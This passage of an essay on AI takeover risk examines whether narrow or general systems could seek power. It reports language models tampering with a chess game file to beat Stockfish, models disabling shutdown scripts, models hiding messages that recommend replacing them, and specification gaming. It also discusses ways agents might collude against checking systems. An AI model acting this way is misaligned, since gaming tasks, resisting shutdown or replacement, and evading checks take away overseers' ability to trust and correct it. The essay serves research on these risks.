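In one game it was losing to the chess engine Stockfish, o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then tampered with the game, and Stockfish resigned.

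The percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers often change their models without announcing it. o1-preview tampered more often in early tests, which the team left out. Its rate later fell, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. The study probably underestimates R1, because its servers were so busy during the tests that it had less time to think.

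Stockfish plays chess far better than any of these models, but it has never done anything like this. It runs as an ordinary program, often with permission to change files on its owner's computer, but the permission makes no difference because its search covers only chess moves. A language model can also represent the game as something that happens on a computer, so its options can include other ways to win.

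That wider knowledge would have helped the models little if they had been able to submit only legal moves, because they would have had to play on and lose. The experiment therefore supports both explanations, a broad world model and broad means of action, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

The models were weak at chess compared with engines, and a person with ordinary computer skills could have done what they did. Trying to win by going outside the game evidently didn't require superhuman skill, though only about one in six of o1-preview's attempts worked. This fits Carlsmith's idea that capability affects whether a system can take power, while planning and strategic awareness affect whether it tries.

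### Criticisms and follow-ups

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objects to the word "cheating", López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. Bergstrom thinks the word anthropomorphises a model that solved the task it was given with the moves available to it. López adds that the models may not have been properly instructed to keep to legal moves, and that ignoring such instructions would have been a clearer failure. The instruction to win was ambiguous, and a programmer might have a good reason to change a game file, such as testing how Stockfish handles a lost position.

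This is a strong objection to the claim that the models knowingly broke the rules, but a much weaker one to the comparison with engines. Even if the models misunderstood the task, they found a way to win that no chess engine could have included in its search.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, objects to how Palisade counted hacks. Palisade included unexpected chess moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse the engine, but a language model that plays a strange move may just be playing badly. Counting only attempts to rewrite the position, the critique gives rates of 8 per cent for R1 and 74 per cent for o3, a later OpenAI model, and accepts that the claim holds for o3.

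Summerfield and colleagues argue more broadly that research on scheming AI resembles the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes and saw sentences where the apes may have been signing almost at random until they got food. Summerfield and colleagues want AI studies to include control conditions and to avoid words that imply beliefs or desires when a simpler explanation is available.

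Palisade reports a larger effect with o3 than in its original experiment. In separate tests, it found that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, even after explicit instructions not to. A chess engine can't represent an off switch. Summerfield and colleagues are cautious about these tests too, because the models were also instructed to finish a task, and a model that responds inconsistently to conflicting instructions isn't necessarily trying to survive.

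Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regard the chess test as a single toy setting. For their more systematic follow-up, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, they built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its users didn't intend. In one, an AI agent had to record confirmed sales but could meet its quota only by logging an invalid one. Every leading model they tested exploited the scoring in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

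They also included the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues recommend. A model worked as an email assistant and decided which messages its user should read. One message recommended replacing the email assistant with a better one. In the control version, the message recommended replacing a different assistant, used for the messaging service Slack. The score was

max(0, h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ is how often the model told the user to ignore the first message and h₂ is how often it did so for the second. If a model hid the first message 30 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent of the time, it would score 20 per cent. Subtracting the control removes cases where the model just thought that messages about software were unimportant.

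Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then compared four pairs of open models before and after trial-and-error training in reasoning. The training raised the average rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 per cent, which supports Palisade's original hypothesis. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than in other tasks, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems. Explicitly telling the models not to exploit particular features reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, so ambiguous instructions are only part of the explanation.

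These models acted to get a better result on the task in front of them, and none tried to gain lasting power over anyone. The experiments are evidence that broad knowledge lets a system leave its assigned task, which is only one part of what a takeover would require.

### Catastrophe without agency

Some people will think the missing property doesn't matter, because a narrow system can cause a catastrophe without having any goals. A protein design model could help someone start a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even their Scientist AI, which they designed not to be an agent, could help a malicious user design biological weapons or produce propaganda.

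Accidents can be just as serious. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. The system had no objective beyond detecting launches, but its mistake could have contributed to a nuclear war.

In misuse and accidents, unlike in takeover, the AI system isn't working against the people who try to stop it. This makes them different kinds of risk, but not necessarily smaller ones. Carlsmith's threshold includes some fairly weak systems, so a biological model well below it could be more dangerous than an agent just above it, and a government with a limited budget might reasonably deal with the biological model first.

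A narrow system could also add to the takeover risk from a more general one. Bengio and colleagues describe a hostile superintelligence that secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus. People might design a vaccine quickly but still need months or years to test and manufacture it. If the superintelligence used a specialised biological model to design the virus, that model would have contributed to a takeover without having goals of its own.

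### Legal tests in the European Union and the United States

Lawmakers have also had to decide whether narrow systems need the same rules as general ones. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

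The Commission says that this amount of computing is typical for a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on a large dataset. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so training a billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²³, operations.

The amount of computing alone doesn't determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), explains that the guidelines exclude models that can do only narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images, even if they exceed the computing threshold for that category. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds weather forecasting and gaming to the examples. A model below the threshold can still count if it is general enough.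 Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and adds duties such as testing and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of October 2023 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for one kind of specialised model, those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

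The table applies both tests to some invented models.

| Model | Training operations | EU guidelines of 2025 | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | No report |
| Model trained mainly on protein sequences | 10²⁴ | Probably not general-purpose | Report |
| Chatbot | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | No report |
| Larger chatbot | 2 × 10²⁶ | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Report |

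The tests disagree about the protein model because they address different problems. The EU's test checks for generality, which is close to the property Bengio and colleagues emphasise. Freshfields notes that the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality, because language is central to reasoning and representing knowledge. The lower American threshold makes most sense as a response to misuse, since a model can help someone design a pathogen even if it can do little else.

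The European test is more relevant to takeover risk, but neither test measures planning or strategic awareness, which are much harder to measure than computing power. The EU's exclusion of narrow models doesn't mean they are safe in every use, and other parts of the AI Act regulate AI systems according to their use.

### Properties that go together

To find out which property matters most, researchers would ideally compare systems that each lack exactly one. Four yes-or-no properties can combine in 16 ways, and four of those combinations lack exactly one property. Existing systems are poor examples of these four combinations.

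Trading algorithms come closest to missing only a broad world model, although they probably outperform the best human traders only in speed. The language models in the chess experiment come closest to missing only superhuman skill in a field that grants power. They went outside the game, which no engine has done, but they also had different means of action from engines.

Systems that lack only planning or only means of action are harder to find. A system lacking only planning would have superhuman skill, broad knowledge and real means of action, but no objective. The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues is similar, though they would also restrict its actions. A system lacking only means of action may be impossible to build because, as they point out, even an AI system confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through its operators.

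The properties tend to occur together for practical reasons. Engineers who want a chess engine train it on chess and let it output only chess moves, so its knowledge and its means of action are narrow for the same reason. A model trained on much of the internet knows about many things, which gives engineers good reason to connect it to tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single addition can raise several of their grades at once. For example, better reasoning may increase both an agent's autonomy and the complexity of the goals it can handle.

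Chess engines are therefore strong evidence that superhuman skill, even combined with planning, isn't enough to make a system seek power. The evidence that a narrow world model is what keeps them harmless is weaker. It comes mostly from how these programs work, the imperfect example of trading algorithms, and one chess experiment in which at least two properties changed at once.

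## Joining narrow tools through a coordinating agent

Suppose a company installs Stockfish, AlphaFold and a trading algorithm on one computer. None of these programs can use another's output. Stockfish, for example, can't take a protein structure as input. So although the computer has superhuman skills in several fields, it is no more likely to seek power than three separate computers running one program each.

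The company then adds a coordinating agent, an AI that chooses when to call specialised tools and what to do with their results. Suppose it is a large language model that can start programs, read their output, write code and send email. The company tells it to find a malaria drug and to pay for the work with trading profits. The agent can use AlphaFold to predict the structure of a protein from the malaria parasite, pick a molecule that might block the protein, order that molecule by email, and set the trading algorithm's budget to cover the bill.

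| Question | What the tools bring | What the coordinator brings |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work grant power? | Skill at one step of drug research, and trading profits | The steps in between, if it can do them well |
| Does the system plan? | Chess moves and trades | Plans that use several tools |
| What does its world model cover? | Chess, molecules and prices | Companies, money, computers and the people who can switch it off |
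| What can it do? | Trade with real money | Send email, run code and spend the profits |

Only the coordinator could work out that the money in the trading account would pay for a second server, or that a copy of itself on that server would survive if the company shut down the first. The trading algorithm would only supply the money. Stockfish would still add nothing, because choosing chess moves doesn't help with a malaria project.

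Combining narrow tools with a coordinating agent doesn't automatically meet Carlsmith's capability condition, because a poor coordinator might use excellent tools badly. The program that connects the tools also doesn't have to be an agent. A script that runs AlphaFold every night and saves the results connects programs without adding any plans or knowledge of people.

### General intelligence as a collection of services

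In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a way to get the benefits of such combinations without a single powerful agent. He expects advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translating a document or designing an engine. One of these services would be developing new ones. The collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, though no single system in it would need goals beyond its own task.

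Drexler compares this to a large company. Its chemists, accountants and engineers learn their jobs separately, and the manager who coordinates them needs only a little of what each one knows. He also describes a way for software to match requests to services. Each request and each service gets a list of numbers, called a vector, and similar tasks get similar vectors. The software then looks for the service whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the request's, using the formula

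similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first measuring how much a task involves molecules and the second how much it involves markets. A request to predict how a drug binds might be (0.9, 0.1), a protein predictor (1, 0) and a trading service (0, 1). The request's similarity is 0.99 to the protein predictor and 0.11 to the trading service, so it goes to the protein predictor. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a service that builds new ones.

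A dispatcher like this needs no objective beyond finding the best match, and no information about who owns the computers. In Drexler's model, even the coordinator can be narrow. He thinks some services can have broad knowledge, though. A translation system would benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, but its job ends when it delivers the text. It would still lack strategic awareness if it didn't use that knowledge to make plans.

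Drexler acknowledges that a collection of services could appear to pursue power. Useful software gets more computers and better protection because people want to keep using it, much as Stockfish attracts donated processor time. He compares this to the growth of an economy, which doesn't require a single planner. But he warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people might deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

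### Why people turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern responds to proposals that AI should only supply information and leave every action to humans. Gwern argues that people will not be content with such tools because the humans would become the slowest part of the process. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed, a limit that a competitor can avoid by removing the person.

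People have already coordinated narrow tools in "advanced chess", where a human and an engine play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several engines suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. The human's role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

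Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at finding answers, because an agent can decide which data to collect, how long to calculate and which database to consult. A medical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs, and an agent can similarly save effort by using the results of each experiment to choose the next. Because an agent can always choose not to act, the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool.

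Gwern points out that this last argument depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument also concerns only performance. A company might reasonably choose a slightly worse tool to avoid the risks of an agent, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the move to agents.

Drexler thinks the pressure to take people out of decisions depends on the kind of decision. Fast reactions are an advantage in markets and on battlefields, so people have strong reasons to automate tactical choices. Strategic choices have higher stakes and leave more time for someone to evaluate the advice. A drug company would lose a lot of time if a person had to approve every AlphaFold prediction, but hardly any if a person chose which disease to work on. This is a good reply to the argument that people will be removed because they are too slow, though it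 is weaker if an agent also makes better strategic choices than people do.

AI companies have since moved in the direction Gwern predicted. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Its companion page, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that the companies are turning their systems into agents because customers want agents.

### Planning by a group of specialised systems

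A group of systems can plan even if none of its members does. Carlsmith imagines automating the strategic work of a chief executive with several specialised systems. One generates plans, a second predicts how each plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them is trying to raise earnings, but together they plan towards that goal because their designers connected them for that purpose.

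The separate parts make it easier to include people. For example, a human could replace the system that predicts the judges' opinion. But Carlsmith points out that this makes little difference if the person's work doesn't meaningfully constrain the rest of the system. An executive who approves every plan without reading it is no more of a safeguard than a program that approves every plan automatically.

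Bengio and colleagues are concerned that narrow agents might combine without anyone designing them to. Two agents with complementary skills, such as hacking and persuasion, might each achieve more by cooperating at people's expense. Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms similarly kept prices high without being told to. To escape human control together, however, the two agents would also need strategic awareness.

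Drexler replies that developers can make collusion difficult. He recommends having many question-answering systems check one another's answers. The systems should differ in training, information and objectives, and should not remember earlier problems. A single honest critic should be enough to expose a deception. Suppose a deception among ten systems works only if all of them join, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of joining. The chance that all ten join is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

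If the ten systems are identical copies that receive the same information, they will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that all of them join could be close to 50 per cent. Bengio and colleagues single out copies and improved versions of the same system as likely to collude, because they may share goals. Drexler's safeguard therefore depends on differences between the systems, but developers save money by using copies of one model with different instructions.

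### The Virtual Lab

In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University and the research institute Biohub combined language-model agents with specialised protein tools to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. They wanted the nanobodies to attach to JN.1 and KP.3, two newer variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. Mutations had helped these variants evade several existing antibodies.

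The researchers began with a "principal investigator" agent to lead the work and a critic to look for mistakes. According to IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery*, they gave these two the goal and told them to create the other team members. *The Virtual Lab*, the study's preprint, explains that the agents discussed plans in team meetings and carried out specific tasks in individual meetings. All the agents ran on the same general language model, so the "immunologist" differed from the "computational biologist" mainly in its instructions.

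The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from scratch. They built a procedure around three tools. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, estimated how plausible each mutation was. A version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins predicted how the altered nanobody would fit against the virus. Rosetta, a molecular modelling program, refined the structure and estimated how strongly the two would bind. The agents combined the results into a weighted score, which has the general form

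S = w₁E + w₂A − w₃R

Here E is ESM's rating, A is AlphaFold's score, R is the binding energy from Rosetta, and each w is a weight. The R term has a minus sign because lower energy means tighter binding.

The work took a few days, according to Stanford University (2025), and produced 92 designs. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly* reports that the laboratory of John Pak, one of the study's senior authors, then tested them. Bacteria produced more than 90 per cent of the designs as soluble proteins. Two designs stood out in the binding tests. One could now attach to both JN.1 and KP.3 and still attached strongly to the original virus. The other could now attach to JN.1 and attached to the original virus better than before.

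The tools supplied most of the specialised skill, and the agents decided how to use them. Two promising nanobodies out of 92 is a useful result for a few days' design work, but skilled people using the same three tools might have done as well. A nanobody that attaches to a virus also may not stop an infection or be safe for patients.

*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as autonomous and puts the human contribution at about 1 per cent of the content it generated. People mattered more to the project than that figure suggests. The researchers chose the virus and set the goal, which took few words, and people did all the laboratory work. Kim and colleagues also note that the quality of the agents' work depended heavily on how the agendas were written. Swanson and colleagues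 more accurately call the project a collaboration between AI and humans.

### Google's AI co-scientist and an automated laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, divides research among agents that all run on one general model, Gemini. A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise or combine them. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and gives each an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. The agents can search the web and use specialised models such as AlphaFold.

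In one test, the co-scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose several of its suggestions for testing, and some of those drugs suppressed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days it proposed an explanation that his team had taken years to reach and had not yet published. The team had already published parts of the answer, though, so the system mainly put them together. In both tests, people chose the question and did the experiments.

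The laboratory work can also be automated. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5, a general language model, to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein using the contents of broken-open cells. GPT-5 designed batches of chemical mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40 per cent lower than the previous best.

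People still chose the goal, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and supervised the equipment. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. GPT-5 is a general model with broad knowledge, and it caused thousands of real experiments, but its physical means of action were narrow because it could only choose what went into the mixtures through this connection. The experiment tested only one protein, so the same mixtures might work less well for others.

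### Errors that pass between tools

A long chain of tools can fail even if each tool is usually right. Suppose a project has ten steps, each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The project then succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a checker catches and corrects half of the errors at each step, each step succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time and the project succeeds about 78 per cent of the time.

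A critic that runs on the same model as the other agents may help less than this, because it may share their mistaken beliefs. Kim and colleagues report that the Virtual Lab's critic still found errors in code and reasoning. They also report that teams of agents without specialised roles repeated themselves and often failed to agree on an effective strategy. A reader can find errors in code and reasoning from the text alone, but a critic can't tell from a discussion whether a nanobody will bind.

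Tools are supposed to help with this by reporting how confident they are. But when Masters and colleagues destroyed a molecule's binding site, AlphaFold 3 often still confidently placed the molecule there. A coordinator that relied on the confidence score would pass this mistake on to the next tool, which might then spend days refining a molecule that can't bind.

Searching through many candidates makes the problem worse. If a tool scores 100 equally good designs with random errors that have a standard deviation (typical size) of one point, the highest-scoring design will on average appear about 2.5 points better than it is. This happens because the coordinator picks the design whose score was raised most by error. Combining several tools reduces this effect if their errors are independent, but helps much less if the tools learned from the same data.

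People can have similar trouble judging the answers their tools give. Gwern gives the example of drivers who follow a navigation system's directions and gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. The most reliable check is often an experiment, such as the binding tests in Pak's laboratory. Later checks on a drug include trials on patients, which can take years and which no software can complete alone.

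These weaknesses limit what current combinations can achieve, and so how much power they could gain. But they do less to stop a coordinator from trying to gain power. An agent could misjudge protein structures and still understand that its owners can switch it off. Engineers are also working to fix these weaknesses because they make the systems less useful.

### Whether narrow parts keep the whole safe

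The argument that a system made of narrow parts stays safe depends on people controlling the connections between them. Engineers can decide which parts may exchange information, record what passes between them, and require a person's approval at important points. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting each narrow agent's actions to its own field, such as operating a robot for drug discovery. They also suggest having their Scientist AI estimate the risk of harm from each proposed action and block those with too high a risk.

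The checks would restrict even a coordinator with broad knowledge, provided it couldn't get around them. But Bengio and colleagues say that the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. To assess an unusual order for chemicals, for example, it might need to know about chemistry, terrorism and the company's other projects. Keeping a collection of narrow agents safe may therefore require a system with broad knowledge, though that system would not need goals.

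A coordinating agent needs to know more about the world as the work becomes more varied, and the Virtual Lab and the AI co-scientist both use general models. Carlsmith notes that separate specialised systems can be hard to coordinate, which is one reason people might prefer a single general assistant to separate ones for email, travel and research. Developers who want narrow tools to work together therefore have a reason to add the broad knowledge that the tools lack.

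A planning tool could recommend this step. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking such a tool for the best way to achieve a goal using all of its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan might be to run it as an agent. The argument applies only to tools with much broader knowledge than AlphaFold has.

Narrow tools also remain available to agents that people build later. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that tools which are harmless today could make a future agent more dangerous as soon as it arrives. This warning is sound, because an agent that could use a superhuman hacking program would not need to be superhuman at hacking itself. The essay tentatively suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing work on planning tools, so that agents appear before the tools become too powerful. That is risky, since the agents are the part that might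 seek power.

Keeping the tools narrow is therefore enough only if the coordinator is narrow too. A fixed script that sends sequences to AlphaFold and ranks the results can't form a plan to gain power, however good its tools become. If engineers replace the script with a general language model and give it a budget and an email account, the system may be able to form such a plan, and tests of the tools alone would not detect the change.

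## General models that acquire superhuman skills

A coordinating agent gets its specialised skills from other programs, but one model can instead be trained on so many tasks that it has the skills itself. Such a model already has knowledge about companies, computers and people that Stockfish and AlphaFold lack, so a lack of such knowledge doesn't keep it below the threshold. Whether it reaches the threshold depends much more on how good it is at the tasks that grant power.

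### Why training on many tasks helps some skills and not others

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. Each task has a direction of change that would reduce the model's errors at that task fastest. Call these directions g₁ and g₂ for two tasks. If the model trains on both at once, one small step reduces its error at the first task by roughly

η(g₁ · g₁ + g₁ · g₂)

where η is the size of the step and the dots multiply matching numbers and add up the results, as in Drexler's matching of requests to services. The second term is the effect of the other task. Suppose a tiny model has only two parameters, g₁ is (3, 1) and g₂ is (2, −1). The first term is 10 and the second is 5, so practice at the second task speeds up learning at the first by half. If g₂ were (−2, 1), the second term would be −5, and the second task would halve the progress.

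Training on one task improves performance on another when both require some of the same skills. For example, writing a program and writing a proof both require keeping track of several conditions at once. When two tasks have little in common, the second term is close to zero, and even extensive training on one does almost nothing for the other.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes language models' weakness at chess to their training data. Step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems are abundant online, but people who analyse chess games rarely write out their reasoning in that much detail. The training text therefore contains many chess moves but few explanations of how to find them.

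Trial-and-error training can widen the gap, because it reinforces successful attempts and needs some successes to start with. If a model solves a type of problem with probability p and makes eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 94 per cent. If its chance on each attempt is 0.1 per cent, that figure falls to 0.8 per cent. A model that is already fair at mathematics therefore gets something to learn from on nearly every problem, while one that is very weak at chess learns almost nothing, even though a computer can check chess answers perfectly.

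Tang and colleagues got around this by having Stockfish solve puzzles and a language model write explanations, as if it were discovering each solution for itself. They trained a small model, C1, first on the explanations and then by trial and error. C1 went from solving almost no puzzles to solving 48.1 per cent, more than the model that had written its explanations (40.8 per cent) but fewer than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 (76.7 per cent). Its new skill did not extend to whole games of chess. When other researchers had C1 play against engines, it lost all 32 games.

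Leading models are also uneven in subjects that matter more. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared models on indexes that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

### Chess strength from 2023 to 2026

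Chess is a good way to track this unevenness because it has a long-established rating system and engines can evaluate every move. A language model usually plays by reading a description of the position, writing its reasoning and replying with a move. It has no search program like Stockfish's.

In 2023, people discovered that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model designed to write English text, could play chess about as well as a skilled human. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, lost to it. GPT-4, a more advanced model overall, could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

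Two years later most models were still poor players. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested more than 50 models against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Most could not beat it consistently, although they could ask for a list of legal moves. Models trained to reason at length won 45 per cent of their games on average. The others won less than 1 per cent and usually lost by failing to return a valid answer.

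The better models then played an engine with adjustable strength. Kolasani and colleagues estimated each model's rating by finding the one at which its expected total score would equal its actual score. For example, a player rated 750 should score about 24 points in 30 games against an engine rated 500, and 15 in 30 games against one rated 750, so a model that scores 39 in all has a rating of about 750. OpenAI's o3, at its low setting for reasoning effort, reached about 758 on Chess.com's scale, which is only slightly above the average for players on that website.

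In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of the leading models of February 2026 play 40 games without a list of legal moves. On a scale that sets the weakest model to zero, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1,325 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236. That gap gives Gemini an expected score of 99.8 per cent against Claude, although both were among their makers' best models at the time.

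The most recent figures come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* on ChessBenchLLM, a hobby site that tests models against engines with well-established ratings on the website Lichess. The table shows each model's rating there at its best-rated setting in November 2026. It also shows results from *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, for which Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) played 32 games with each model and also used a Lichess scale.

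| Player | Built for chess? | ChessBenchLLM | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | No | 2,243 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | No | 2,178 | 2,201 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | 1,996 | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | No | 1,867 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (OpenAI, 2023) | No | 1,643 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No | 1,587 | 2,071 |
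| o3 (OpenAI) | No | 1,334 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No | 523 | Not tested |
| QUEEN | Yes | Not tested | 2,697 |
| Median human grandmaster | | | 2,730 |

These ratings are rough. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games, so its true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 2,038 to 2,449. GPT-5.6 Sol's two ratings differ by almost 500 points, perhaps because the tests used different instructions and opponents. According to ChessBenchLLM, the models would probably do worse against people, who are better than engines at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

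The trend is still clear. On this one scale, the best general model is about 900 points stronger than o3, released in April 2025. But progress has been erratic. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, plays far worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did in 2023, although it is better at almost everything else.

ChessBenchLLM puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2,130 on the scale used for human tournaments, the level of a strong club player. Its expected score against the best humans is about 2 per cent, and Stockfish beats those humans as easily as they would beat Gemini 4 Carbon. General models also still attempt illegal moves, which no engine does. About 0.5 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's first attempts at a move are illegal, so over 40 moves it has about an 18 per cent chance of attempting at least one illegal move.

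Memorisation may account for part of the models' skill. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions that appear nowhere else. When Epoch published it that December, the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent, far below GPT-5's score on Tang and colleagues' puzzles, which came from a public collection. The reason may instead be that the new puzzles are harder. Five experienced players each tried a sample of about 20, and the best two solved 75 per cent.

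### Language models built for chess

QUEEN plays nearly as well as a typical grandmaster, but it was trained specifically on chess rather than picking up the game through general training. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to one of Leela Chess Zero's networks and trained the connection until the language model could tell where the pieces were and what they could do. They then improved QUEEN over seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained a position and the positions after its three most promising moves, another model merged these explanations into a better one, and QUEEN trained on that explanation.

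These rounds raised QUEEN's rating from 1,782 to 2,697. But when the researchers replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces, the early version's rating fell from 1,782 to 514. Most of QUEEN's chess skill therefore depends on a narrow network, and the language model mainly puts it into words.

A narrow system can also take instructions in English. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess network on 1.07 billion human games and then taught it to follow requests about style, such as castling queenside and attacking with pawns. The network can only choose moves. Badanin also cites a 270-million-parameter network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 without any search. This network is tiny compared with general models, but it plays chess better than all of them.

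Chess is one field where specialized systems have kept a large lead over general models. If the same were true of every field, general models would lack advanced capability as Carlsmith defines it.

### Mathematical proofs

General models have done mathematics that no human could. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general model. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

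Less than two weeks later, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

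People still took part in some of this work. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Carlsmith's condition requires a system to come close to fully automating its task, so a strict reading might exclude that proof. The invariant subspace result would be harder to exclude, because an Anthropic model found the argument and the researchers confirmed it.

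Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate. A model can do all the work by writing, and a computer can check the result within hours or days. Unlike a biologist with a predicted protein structure, a mathematician with a correct proof has almost nothing left to do. Superhuman skill at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model could automate research that depends on experiments.

Mathematics also brings less power than most other research, because anyone can use a published theorem and the person who proves it gains mainly prestige. A secret method of breaking common encryption would bring more power, as would mathematical skill that carried over to designing better AI systems. So mathematics meets the "superhuman" part of Carlsmith's condition much more clearly than the "power-granting" part.

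### Protein design

Biology is a better test of power because it can produce medicines and weapons. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to all five intended targets. UA.News (2026), summarising a report in Nature, said about 11 per cent of the designs succeeded.

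That rate is more useful than it sounds, since a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design independently has an 11 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

1 − 0.89²⁰ = 0.90

Some targets are harder than others, and designs for the same target tend to fail together, so the real chance would often be lower.

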